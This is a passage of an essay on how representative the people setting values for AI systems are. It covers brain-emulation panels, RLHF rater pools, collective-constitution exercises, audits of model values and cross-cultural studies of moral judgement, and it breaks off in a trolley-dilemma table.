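The technology could also come first from China. The Fudan simulation relied heavily on guesswork and ran at 1/120th of real speed, but it shows that Chinese researchers are willing to attempt simulations at the scale of the human brain. A pool recruited around laboratories in Shanghai or Beijing would probably be educated and from an industrialized society, like WEIRD samples. It would not be Western, and China is not a democracy in the sense meant by the acronym. Its members might be well off by Chinese standards, but China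 is poorer per person than the United States. Surveys would be needed to find out how far their values differ from those of Americans.

Such a pool would represent humanity no better. Many Americans would presumably object if an all-Chinese panel announced what humanity values, and people in China could raise the same objection to an American one. Either government might also prefer candidates it considered loyal, which would mean selecting people directly for their moral and political views.

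### Whether cheap scanning would solve the problem

This may be too pessimistic about cost. The first worm brain map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron to trace, and recent projects on small animals have cut that to about $100. Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that a mouse brain map once expected to cost $1 billion could soon cost closer to $30 million. The LessWrong post predicts that advanced AI will make tracing practically free, and will make a human emulation possible perhaps a year or so after AI reaches that level.

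AI may have less effect on the physical work. The same post estimates that scanning one person in a year would still take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Schons also doubts that AI can speed up tissue handling much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast it can be done. If both are right, AI could make a scan something a large organization can afford but most people cannot. The microscopes would be reusable, however, so later scans should cost less than the first.

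High costs might make it easier to include people from far away. A psychologist with a few thousand dollars can't easily afford to recruit subjects on another continent. But if a scan costs $1 billion, spending $1 million per person on travel, translation and local partners would raise the total by only 0.1%. Any organization that could afford to emulate people could therefore afford to recruit them from anywhere, so a skewed pool would be much harder to excuse than it is in psychology.

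The organizers would still have to want a varied pool, and money could pay for travel more easily than it could earn people's trust. Offering a poor person a large sum for a procedure that destroys the brain would also be indefensible if the person were still healthy. Waiting for natural death would avoid this problem, but it would fill the pool with people who had died old or ill, so the sample could be skewed towards 80-year-olds, much as psychology's samples were skewed towards 20-year-olds.

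If a panel had 20 places shared out by population, the United States would get one at most, and the great majority of countries would get none. The organizers could balance the panel on only a few characteristics, such as region, sex and schooling, so they would have to decide which differences between people matter most for moral questions. Counts of scanners and blood samples can't settle that, because they don't measure what people value.

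## Who has been asked to set values for AI systems

AI companies already have to decide whose judgements to build into a powerful system. People all over the world ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about their work, health and marriages, and the companies shape the answers partly by recruiting people to rate them. Choosing these raters is the nearest existing case to choosing a panel of deliberators. But raters have a much smaller role than deliberators would, because they usually spend only a few minutes on each question and don't control how their ratings are used.

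### How ratings shape a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast number of documents. Developers then train it to behave like an assistant. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers use its predictions to score the language model's answers, and adjust the language model until it scores well. The second model stands in for the raters on millions of questions they never saw.

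Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) report in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and university students from WEIRD backgrounds. They also point out that merging everyone's choices into a single score leaves out why people disagreed and how strongly they felt. If 70 of 100 raters prefer blunt advice and 30 prefer tact, the model may learn to be blunt with everybody. A more representative sample would change the percentages, but the majority's preference would still prevail.

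Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also trains its models on a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model judges which answers best fit the principles, and its judgments replace many of the human ratings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote an early principle that favoured whichever answer was "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". To apply it, the model had to predict what non-western people, who make up most of humanity, would object to.

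### Attempts to ask more people

Several organizations have tried to consult a wider public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the winning ones. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings on subjects where cultures disagree, and linked each rating to a profile of the rater. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared preferences in five countries and released a large set of ratings called Community Alignment. OpenAI, in *Collective alignment* (2025), asked participants to rank answers to contested questions, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document setting out how its models should behave.

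Other exercises asked people about AI more generally. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds of consultation in 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with Claude users, and Anthropic (2026) surveyed the American public, including people who don't use AI.

| Exercise | People | Countries | Recruitment | Who was missing |
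| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 | United States | Survey company's sample, representative by age, gender, income and geography | Other countries; people unfamiliar with generative AI |
| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | 1,500 | 75 | Online crowdworkers; representative samples only for Britain and the US | People who don't speak English |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 | 5 | Representative sample in each country | Other countries |
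| OpenAI | About 1,000 | 19 | Opt-in participants | People who can't read English |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Over 6,000 | 70 | Samples meant to represent the world | Most countries in any depth |
| Anthropic, interviews | 80,508 | 159 | Invitation to everyone with a Claude account | People who don't use Claude |
| Anthropic, US survey | 51,993 | United States | Online polling panel | Other countries; people who are offline |

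A sample drawn from many countries can still be narrow. PRISM covered 75 countries, but Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that over 40% of its participants came from the United States or Britain, and over 65% were white. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States. Anthropic interviewed people in 159 countries and 70 languages, but about half of them were in North America, Western Europe or Oceania. About 2,000, or 2.5%, were from sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15% of the world's people.

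Spreading a small sample evenly across many countries creates a different problem, because each country has too few participants to show how its people disagree with one another. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports an eighth round of consultation with 1,041 people in 64 countries, or about 16 per country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang and colleagues, covers far more people in far fewer countries. Its dataset is also less tied to English, with 66% of the comparisons in other languages, including Hindi and Portuguese.

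Language requirements can undo much of the benefit of recruiting abroad. In India or Kenya, people who read English comfortably tend to have more schooling than their neighbours, so an English-only exercise adds countries but still selects for educated people. OpenAI let participants explain their choices in their native language but required them to read the material in English, and acknowledges that this biased the selection.

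Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background gave poor data. They cited a March 2023 poll in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, and assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much. But that poll suggests the filter could have removed as many as two in five adults. Opinions about AI also vary with familiarity. In Anthropic's US survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. An emulation project that accepted only people who understood emulation might also select for enthusiasm.

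### From answers to rules

Even a perfectly representative group can choose only among the options it sees. Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences vary much more than the answers a model normally gives. If all the answers express similar values, raters with different values have no way to show them. The team therefore generated sets of answers designed to differ from one another.

OpenAI also tried to give participants a wider choice of answers to rank. A model listed different views of the ideal answer, and then a model wrote answers simulating those views (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). This widened the range of opinions participants could rank, but only to include those a model had listed. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer, which partly made up for this limit.

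Organizers then have to combine the responses. Huang and colleagues used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the software multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed:

Score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Group A had 708 members and group B had 386. Suppose 95% of group A and 40% of group B supported a statement. About three quarters of all participants would support it, but it would score 0.38, below the cut-off of about 0.72. The rule protects a minority large enough to form its own group, but not people who are too few to form one or who were never invited.

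Hitzig and colleagues give an example of how less common views can be lost. One question asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria included explaining the Islamic context in which people practise it. The shortened list of four criteria left that out but kept a suggestion to use simple analogies. The team say their short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

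The companies also kept the final say. OpenAI's participants agreed with its Model Spec about 80% of the time, measured by comparing their rankings of answers with those of a model applying the document. OpenAI adopted some of the changes prompted by the disagreements, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or as impractical. It did not check with participants that its proposals matched what they had meant. An emulated panel could write and defend its own conclusions, but this would be an improvement only if the organization running it did not reserve the right to edit them.

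None of this work measured considered values, the ones people still hold after information, argument and reflection. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Responses averaged 40 words, in a survey that typically took 13 minutes. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. A rating exercise can record such a disagreement as agreement, though people deliberating together might discover it within an hour.

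### How researchers audit a model's values

Auditors usually ask a model questions from an opinion survey, then measure how close its answers are to those of people in each country. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) did this with five older models in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. GPT-3.5's answers were closest to those from WEIRD countries, while those of BLOOM, a model built for many languages, were furthest away.

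Zhou and colleagues then asked three AI models whether the answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or regional charters from Asia, Africa and the Arab world. The less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated them. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is. This is thin evidence that WEIRD values are better, because the five models also differ in size and training. Three of them also served as the judges, although manual checks supported the judges' method 91% of the time.

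Countries are not the only groups worth comparing. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested ten recent models against 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, they scored the match between a person and a model as:

Alignment = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of possible answers)

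If a person's answer is 2 on a five-point scale and the model's is 4, the answers differ by 2, so the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A person's score is the average over questions, and a group or country's score is the average over its people.

The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09, or a little under half a step on a five-point question. The match was also better for people who were educated, financially comfortable or not religious, and it was 0.05 higher for Protestants than for Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. So even within Europe, the models were closest to the groups that most resemble the WEIRD stereotype.

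Differences in social make-up explained little of the gaps between countries, which hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country to have the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. But country explained only 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, and adding 15 social characteristics raised this to between 28% and 43%. Most of the variation was therefore among people from the same country with the same social characteristics, so a model aligned with Sweden may still disagree with many Swedes.

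The measure also favors models that answer near the middle of the scale, because those answers are never far from anyone's. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, both tended to answer this way. Wightman and colleagues also dropped eight questions that at least one model would not answer, many of them on controversial topics where groups might differ most. The results also depend on which questions are asked. On a subset about abstract personal values, country explained much less of the variation for most models, though two people who both value tradition may still disagree about same-sex couples.

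A survey answer may also be a poor guide to the advice a model gives. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users in ten countries. Two AI judges scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from the scores a target for each country based on the World Values Survey.

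On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the targets. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, followed by India at 0.82. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the target, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-oriented. The advice was most individualist compared with the targets on women's careers and arranged marriage, but slightly too deferential about challenging a manager.

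The targets are hard to trust, however. Each dilemma's target comes from only one survey question, so the target for seeing a therapist depends on how important people find religion. Some targets also look wrong, implying that Americans accept divorce less than Indians do and that Germans support women's careers less than Nigerians do. Japan scores the maximum of 5 on divorce, which would mean that every Japanese respondent gave the most accepting answer.

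The Japanese result is especially doubtful. Advice for Japanese users averaged about 3.7, which is on the individualist side of the scale, and falls short only because the target is above 4. Advice to Nigerians and Indians plausibly leans towards individualism, which fits the European results, but the exact sizes of the gaps should carry little weight.

### AI stand-ins for missing people

If an emulation project could not scan anyone from some group, its organizers might use an AI model to represent the group instead. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar with 2,000 respondents from 20 countries in an international values survey. They used AI models to turn each person's answers into realistic questions, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. This produced about 500,000 comparisons without any human choosing between the replies.

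Agarwal and colleagues tested whether national differences survived by having a simple program guess which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% using the AI-written comparisons, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the information survived, but some was lost, perhaps partly because the program worked from a compressed summary of the text. The comparisons preserved the variety of views within each country well. The researchers also trained models on the comparisons and checked them against a separate measure of each country's values. The models' average error was up to 28% smaller than that of strong rival methods.

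These stand-ins were based on real people's answers. A model asked to invent a group's views without such answers would have less information, and could fill the gaps with patterns from its training. If it leaned towards the views of educated, secular Europeans, using it to represent rural Nigerians would give the panel another voice like the ones it already had. The model's skew would add to the skew from scanning, and would be harder to notice because the panel would appear to include Nigerians.

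AI advisers could cause similar problems even on a panel of real people. If every deliberator used the same model to summarize arguments and draft conclusions, their views could all shift in the same direction. Using a model could also entrench the views they arrived with. In the Collective Intelligence Project's consultations, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to an AI, and 4.8% said they felt less certain.

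Organizers could test a stand-in for a group by asking the group's members whether it represented their views, but the groups most likely to need a stand-in may be the hardest to consult. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge their models' answers. They had also trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but could not find enough people in either country on the recruitment website they used.

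## Experiments on moral judgement in small-scale and non-Western societies

Researchers have put the same dilemmas, stories and games to people in very different societies to find out whether they judge moral questions differently.

Societies might differ in their moral judgements in several ways, with different effects on a panel drawn from only one of them. They may give different weight to a shared concern, such as whether a harm was deliberate. Outsiders who knew the size of that difference could allow for it when they read the panel's conclusions. Societies may also rank shared concerns differently, with one putting justice above loyalty to a friend and another doing the reverse. A panel would then discuss both concerns but settle conflicts between them in its own way. Most seriously, one society may treat a question as moral while another treats it as a matter of taste, and a panel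 from the second might never put it on the agenda.

### Kohlberg's stages

Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, the most influential account of how moral reasoning develops, relied on interviews about dilemmas. The best known dilemma is about a man called Heinz, who can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife. The druggist charges $2,000 for a dose, ten times what it cost him, and will neither lower the price nor wait for the money, so Heinz breaks in and steals it. Researchers asked people whether Heinz should have done this and why, and scored them mainly on their reasons.

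Kohlberg sorted people's reasons for their moral judgements into three levels. At the pre-conventional level, people judge an act by its consequences for the person doing it, such as punishment. At the conventional level, they appeal to the rules and relationships that hold their group together. At the post-conventional level, they appeal to abstract principles of justice and individual rights. Kohlberg held that people in every culture move through the levels in this order, though only some reach the last.

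In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies that had tested Kohlberg's theory in 27 countries. Pre-conventional and conventional reasoning appeared everywhere. Henrich and colleagues report that every Western urban sample also contained some post-conventional reasoning, but Sachdeva, Singh and Medin report in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* (2011) that it was absent from all eight tribal or village societies in the review. Lack of schooling can't be the whole explanation, because a later study at Kuwait University found that even faculty members scored below the usual level for Western adults.

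Kohlberg's scoring gives reason to doubt that one whole type of moral reasoning is missing, which would be a difference in kind. His highest level describes a morality of justice and individual rights much like that of the US Constitution, and people who reason well in other terms can score badly on it. In Ladakh, a culturally Tibetan region of northern India, Buddhist monks scored lower than laypeople. The researchers concluded that the theory could not adequately account for principles of cooperation and nonviolence. In another study, Indian subjects appealed to the unity of human, animal and plant life, which Kohlberg's theory does not cover. Taiwanese subjects' scores could change depending on whether they reasoned as a son or as a father.

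Carol Gilligan had already made a similar complaint about how Kohlberg's theory treated women. In one interview, a boy called Jake was certain that Heinz should steal the drug, because life matters more than anything else. A girl called Amy talked about what his wife's survival meant to Heinz, and thought there was no single right answer. Kohlberg's scheme would place Amy no higher than the conventional level.

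Snarey concluded that the theory was culturally biased because Kohlberg had developed it largely with urban populations. Boyes and Walker (1988) defended it in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, arguing that the evidence fits a strict sequence of stages across cultures. Both could be right, since people everywhere may move through the earlier stages in the same order even if the last stage is a local ideal.

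The scoring problem may matter more than the missing stage when choosing a panel. Organizers who used Kohlberg's scoring to find mature moral reasoners would have ranked the Ladakhi monks below their neighbours. A test of philosophical competence, like the one suggested for choosing the first uploads, could have the same flaw.

### What counts as a moral matter

Elliot Turiel's rival theory holds that even three-year-olds distinguish moral rules from conventions. A child will typically say that hitting is wrong in any school, whatever the teacher says, but will accept that another school could do without uniforms. The theory also holds that moral rules in every culture concern harm, rights and justice. Research in Korea and Hong Kong partly supports the theory. Children there rated moral offences as more serious than breaches of convention, though they began to make this distinction later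 than American children.

Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged the theory after interviewing people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, who treated many rules about food, clothing and sex roles as moral obligations binding on everybody. One of these rules, which Americans saw as an arbitrary custom, forbade widows to eat fish. Turiel and colleagues replied that people in Bhubaneswar believe fish arouses sexual desire, so a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Indians and Americans may therefore agree that it is wrong to insult a husband and disagree only about the effects of eating fish.

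Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, studied moral judgement using acts chosen to seem harmless to people in every group. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor north-east and Porto Alegre in the wealthy south. In each city they recruited 30 adults and 30 children from a higher social class, and the same numbers from a lower one. The higher-class adults were university students. The lower-class adults included night-school pupils in Recife, maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, and passers-by outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia.

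The interviewers told stories about private acts that many people find offensive. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it (the children did not hear this one). After each story, the interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the listener, and whether somebody should stop or punish the person. They also described one country where people often do the act and another where they never do, and asked whether both customs were acceptable. Someone who said that one of the customs was bad was treating the act as wrong everywhere, rather than as a breach of local convention.

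| Group | Adults who would stop or punish the act | Adults who thought it wrong everywhere | Children who thought it wrong everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recife, lower class | 63% | 70% | 93% |
| Recife, higher class | 35% | 26% | 82% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 57% | 64% | 86% |
| Porto Alegre, higher class | 34% | 29% | 58% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 63% | 63% | 72% |
| Philadelphia, higher class | 19% | 14% | 25% |

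These percentages are averages over all the offensive stories. Among adults, class made a bigger difference than country. In Philadelphia, 80% of the lower-class adults would stop or punish the family that ate its dog, compared with 10% of the students. The share of adults who said the acts were wrong everywhere differed by 35 to 49 percentage points between classes in the same city, but by at most 15 points between cities within the same class.

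Haidt later summarized the study as finding much more variation within nations than between them. The children's answers fit that summary less well, because higher-class children in Recife and Philadelphia differed by 57 points, more than the gap between the classes in any city.

Beliefs about harm do not explain the adults' results. The adults named a victim other than the person acting in only 13% of cases, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm of any kind. The class differences remained when the team analysed only the cases that people had called both harmless and bothersome. Stronger feelings do not explain the results either, since Philadelphians were the most likely to say that the acts would bother them. Many of the students apparently felt some revulsion but did not count it as a reason to condemn anyone.

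The groups disagreed about what counts as a moral matter, but none was unanimous. More than half of the Philadelphia students would have stopped or punished the brother and sister. A panel of such students would probably include somebody willing to raise most of these questions, but that person would often be in a small minority.

The comparison has weaknesses. The team recruited adults differently in each city, and in Philadelphia all the lower-class subjects were Black and all the higher-class ones white. But race can't explain the class gap in Porto Alegre, where everyone was white.

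Haidt and colleagues warn that studies of students can exaggerate how much nations agree about morality. A panel of graduates from many countries might likewise agree mostly because they all went to university, yet take their agreement as evidence about humanity. The team also cites some evidence that students' moral concerns broaden after they leave university, so older graduates might differ less from everyone else.

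### Duty and justice in India and the United States

In 1992, Joan Miller and David Bersoff asked people in India and the United States what someone should do when justice conflicts with a duty to another person. Most Indians put the personal duty first, and most Americans put justice first. Both groups recognize both concerns but tend to rank them differently.

An earlier study by Miller, Bersoff and Harwood found that, in a variety of situations, North Americans saw helping friends and strangers as a personal choice, while almost all the Indian subjects saw it as an obligation. Brazil may share some of this emphasis on personal ties. Haidt and colleagues quote a Brazilian maxim, "for friends, everything; for enemies, the law."

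The contrast between an Indian morality of duty and an American morality of rights is too simple. *Moral Development in Culture* describes objections from anthropologists and psychologists who think that concern for independence and concern for others coexist in people everywhere. The contrast also reflects only what most people answered, and some Indians presumably gave the typical American answer.

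A difference in ranking could still matter a great deal to a panel. Americans and Indians might list the same considerations about whether an official may favour a relative in need, yet recommend different rules. The record of their discussion would look complete, so a reader could find the skew only by examining how they settled each conflict.

### Offers to strangers and excuses for harm

Other experiments have found differences mainly of degree. In the ultimatum game, a researcher gives one player some real money, and that player offers part of it to a stranger. The stranger can accept the offer or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish first player should offer as little as possible. In industrialized countries, where most players have been students, first players typically offer 40% to 50%, and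 the strangers often reject offers below about 30%.

Researchers in two linked projects ran this game and related ones in 23 small-scale societies in Africa, Amazonia, Oceania, Siberia and New Guinea. The preprint by Henrich and colleagues gives results from the second project, with a sample of American adults for comparison. In the dictator game, where the stranger cannot refuse, the Americans offered nearly twice as much as the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania, or the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. In the ultimatum game, however, one small-scale society was at the same end of the range as the United States. The Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea made the highest average offer and the Americans the second highest, and the two groups were equally willing to reject unfair offers.

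In the games, people tended to offer more if they bought and sold more in markets, and if they took part in a world religion. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the games may measure local norms for dealing with money and strangers. If so, a low offer is weak evidence of how someone treats relatives or neighbours. Baumard and Sperber argued that people may also understand the game differently.

Researchers had meanwhile based a theory of human nature on the students' behaviour. In 2000, Nowak, Page and Sigmund modelled how people would play the ultimatum game if evolution had shaped their choices. Their first model did not match what students did, but it did once they added information about players' reputations, and they concluded that humans have an evolved capacity for fairness. But the first model had roughly predicted what people do in some small societies where everyone deals face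 to face, which is to make low offers and not reject them. A panel could likewise produce an elegant explanation of why all humans value something that only people like its members value.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm. They told stories to 322 people across eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles, and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. In each story, someone hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate or the person had a motive, while in others it was an accident or the person had a reason not to do it. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

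Across all the societies, intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by about five. For example, if half the listeners judged an accident to be bad, about five in six would judge the deliberate version to be bad. Intent multiplied the odds by about 20 for theft and by 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect was strongest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Among the Himba of Namibia and on Yasawa, a Fijian island, the researchers found no significant overall effect.

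In a second set of stories from the experiment, one person hit another but had an excuse. People in virtually every society, including Yasawa, largely excused someone who acted in self-defence or who needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not on Yasawa. These results suggest a less extreme conclusion than that of *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, a commentary by Hugo Mercier, which concludes that some cultures do not seem to take intent into account at all.

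Yasawa is in a part of the Pacific where anthropologists have described norms against speculating about other people's reasons. Yasawans may therefore understand intentions but think it improper to guess at them. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reasons for acting affect moral judgement everywhere, but much more in some societies than in others. A panel of only Americans designing a system of punishment would probably care more about the offender's state of mind than many other people would.

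In another story, someone hit a weak person in the sincere belief that this was a praiseworthy way to toughen him up, although the community disagreed. People in all ten societies agreed that this belief was no excuse. Barrett and colleagues suggest that at least a weak belief in objective moral truth may be nearly universal. If so, people harmed by a panel's conclusions might not forgive it merely because its members had followed their own values in good faith.

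### Small samples, translation and unfamiliar questions

Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, wrote that the work by Barrett and colleagues had many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. One limitation is that the samples were so small that researchers could easily miss a real effect. About 32 people took part in each society, and each heard only four stories in the main set. On average, only about 16 people in a society judged the deliberate or motivated version of any one offence, and another 16 judged the accidental or unmotivated version.

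Small samples cast more doubt on claims that something is absent than on very large differences. Chance is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap between the two classes in Philadelphia, even with 30 people in each group. But if interviewers find no post-conventional reasoning in a village, they may have missed the few people who use it. *Societal complexity and moral development* (Edwards, 1975) draws on interviews by university students with 58 people in seven Kenyan communities, an average of about eight per community. Only 14 of the 58 were female.

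Bad translation can also make people look more different than they are. In Snarey's review, the evidence for Kohlberg's sequence was stronger when researchers had adapted the dilemmas properly and interviewed people in their own language. Haidt and colleagues took more care than many researchers. Professionals translated each English or Portuguese script into the other language and back, and judges who spoke only one language then checked the results against the originals.

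Problems caused by unfamiliar questions are harder to fix. In pilot tests for the same study, many children said that eating with one's hands was wrong in every country. The researchers suspected that some thought they were being tested and wanted to seem good, so they began the children's interviews with a practice round about customs that can properly vary. After the practice round, 80% of the lower-class children in Recife still said eating with one's hands was wrong everywhere, and 87% said the same about not wearing a school uniform. Their answers about the dog and the flag may partly reflect the same eagerness to condemn, which is a reason to trust the adults' results more.

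Larger projects, such as the Moral Machine (an online experiment about driverless cars) and replications by many laboratories at once, can reduce the problem of small samples, but researchers still need to find out how people understood the question.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion as a caution

In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues measured how strongly people in 16 societies, 14 of them small-scale, experienced the Müller-Lyer illusion, long the best-known example in discussions of WEIRD samples. They attributed the variation to carpentry, suggesting that people who grow up among square rooms and sharp corners learn to interpret the illusion's arrowheads as corners, which makes one of two equal lines look longer.

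Amir and Firestone present other evidence against this explanation besides the animals and formerly blind people already mentioned. The illusion also works with curves, and with no lines at all, so it doesn't depend on shapes typical of carpentry. It also occurs in senses other than sight. Early fieldwork is a problem for the explanation too. In a 1901 study, every Murray Islander whom the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers tested in the Torres Strait experienced the illusion, though less strongly than English people did. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, Amir and Firestone think it quite likely that the later results came from poor research practices, such as discarding inconvenient data.

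*Beyond Muller-Lyer* disputes their wider conclusion that culture has little effect on basic vision. The researchers tested city dwellers in Britain and the United States, people in a developing Namibian town and people in rural Namibian villages. They more than doubled the number of illusions used in this field. They report profound differences, including in the café wall illusion, where parallel lines appear to slope, and in how people mentally complete partly hidden shapes. Scientific American also describes a preprint in which Himba participants focused on circles in a complex black-and-white pattern, while urban participants first picked out rectangles.

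These findings seriously challenge the view that everybody sees alike. But the most striking examples involve other illusions, so they do not restore the original claim about the Müller-Lyer lines. They also do not show that carpentry causes any of the differences.

Even if Amir and Firestone are entirely right about the illusion, their argument does not undermine the moral findings. Their best evidence is specific to perception. If fish and newly sighted children experience the illusion, growing up among carpentry can't be necessary for it. No comparable evidence suggests that people everywhere share the Philadelphia students' tolerance for eating the family dog. The moral studies also used different tasks and data, so mistakes in Segall's measurements would not affect them.

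Moral judgement may also vary more across cultures than basic vision does. Michael Frank's team compared people in the United States and China and found no strong difference in their responses to an illusion about the size of circles. But when describing a picture, the Chinese participants said more about the background and the Americans more about the objects in front. The tasks that produced differences tended to involve language and slow, effortful reasoning, as deliberation about values would.

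The illusion's history is still a good reason to be careful with striking results from old fieldwork. Of the moral findings, the class gap among adults is fairly secure, because it appeared in all three cities and remained after the researchers accounted for beliefs about harm. The claim that nobody in small-scale societies reasons about abstract rights is much less secure, because it depends on eight societies and a scoring scheme that ranked Buddhist monks below laypeople.

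## Experiments run in many countries at once

Field studies of moral judgement often compare a few dozen people per society. Experiments run through websites or networks of laboratories can reach far more, but their results seem to conflict. After one online experiment, researchers sorted countries into three moral clusters. After another, much the same team reported that people in all 42 countries studied ranked three dilemmas in the same order. Researchers on a separate project tested 28 psychological effects and found little difference between WEIRD sites and others. Much of the conflict arises because the teams compared different things. People in two countries can lean the same way on a moral question but to different degrees.

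### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and somebody has to die. In one dilemma the car can stay on course and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.6 million such choices from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine features, including the age, sex and number of the possible victims. For each feature, the team calculated:

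Preference = (how often players spared characters with the feature) − (how often they spared characters with the opposite feature)

The result for youth was 0.49, so players spared the younger group roughly three times out of four. This was one of the strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Nearly half a million players also gave personal details. The team split these players in two separately by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and in every split both halves leaned the same way on all nine features.

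The team then grouped 130 countries by their preferences. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consisted of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. The same clusters appeared among players who never opened the written descriptions and used only the pictures, so translation is unlikely to explain them.

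These clusters show which countries resemble each other, but the method can't show that they hold three separate moralities. Before grouping the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled all nine preferences by measuring how far each country was from the average relative to the usual spread. A preference on which countries differed only slightly could therefore separate them as much as one on which they differed a lot. The original scores are a better guide to how much the countries disagree.

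The differences seem to be more than noise. The more culturally distant a country was from the United States, as measured from answers to the World Values Survey, the more its players' choices differed from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, players made a bigger distinction between characters of high and low status.

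The players came to a website that had gone viral, and nobody selected them to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues think they may resemble the people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. The first volunteers for brain scanning might be similar, and if so, the players may represent those volunteers better than they represent humanity.

Even a strong preference among millions of players may not be a considered value. In 2017 a German ethics commission, which had time to discuss the principle, ruled that driverless cars must not choose between people by age. That ruling conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data, which came from players clicking on pictures.

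### Three trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

In 2017 the Moral Machine team added three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people and a man could save them by causing one death. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed responses from 70,000 people who answered all three.

| Dilemma | How the man could save the five | Average share choosing the sacrifice |
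| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | Divert the boxcar to a side track, where it kills one person | 81% |
| Loop | Divert it to a track that loops back towards the five, where one person's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a large person off a bridge, so that the body slows it down | 51% |

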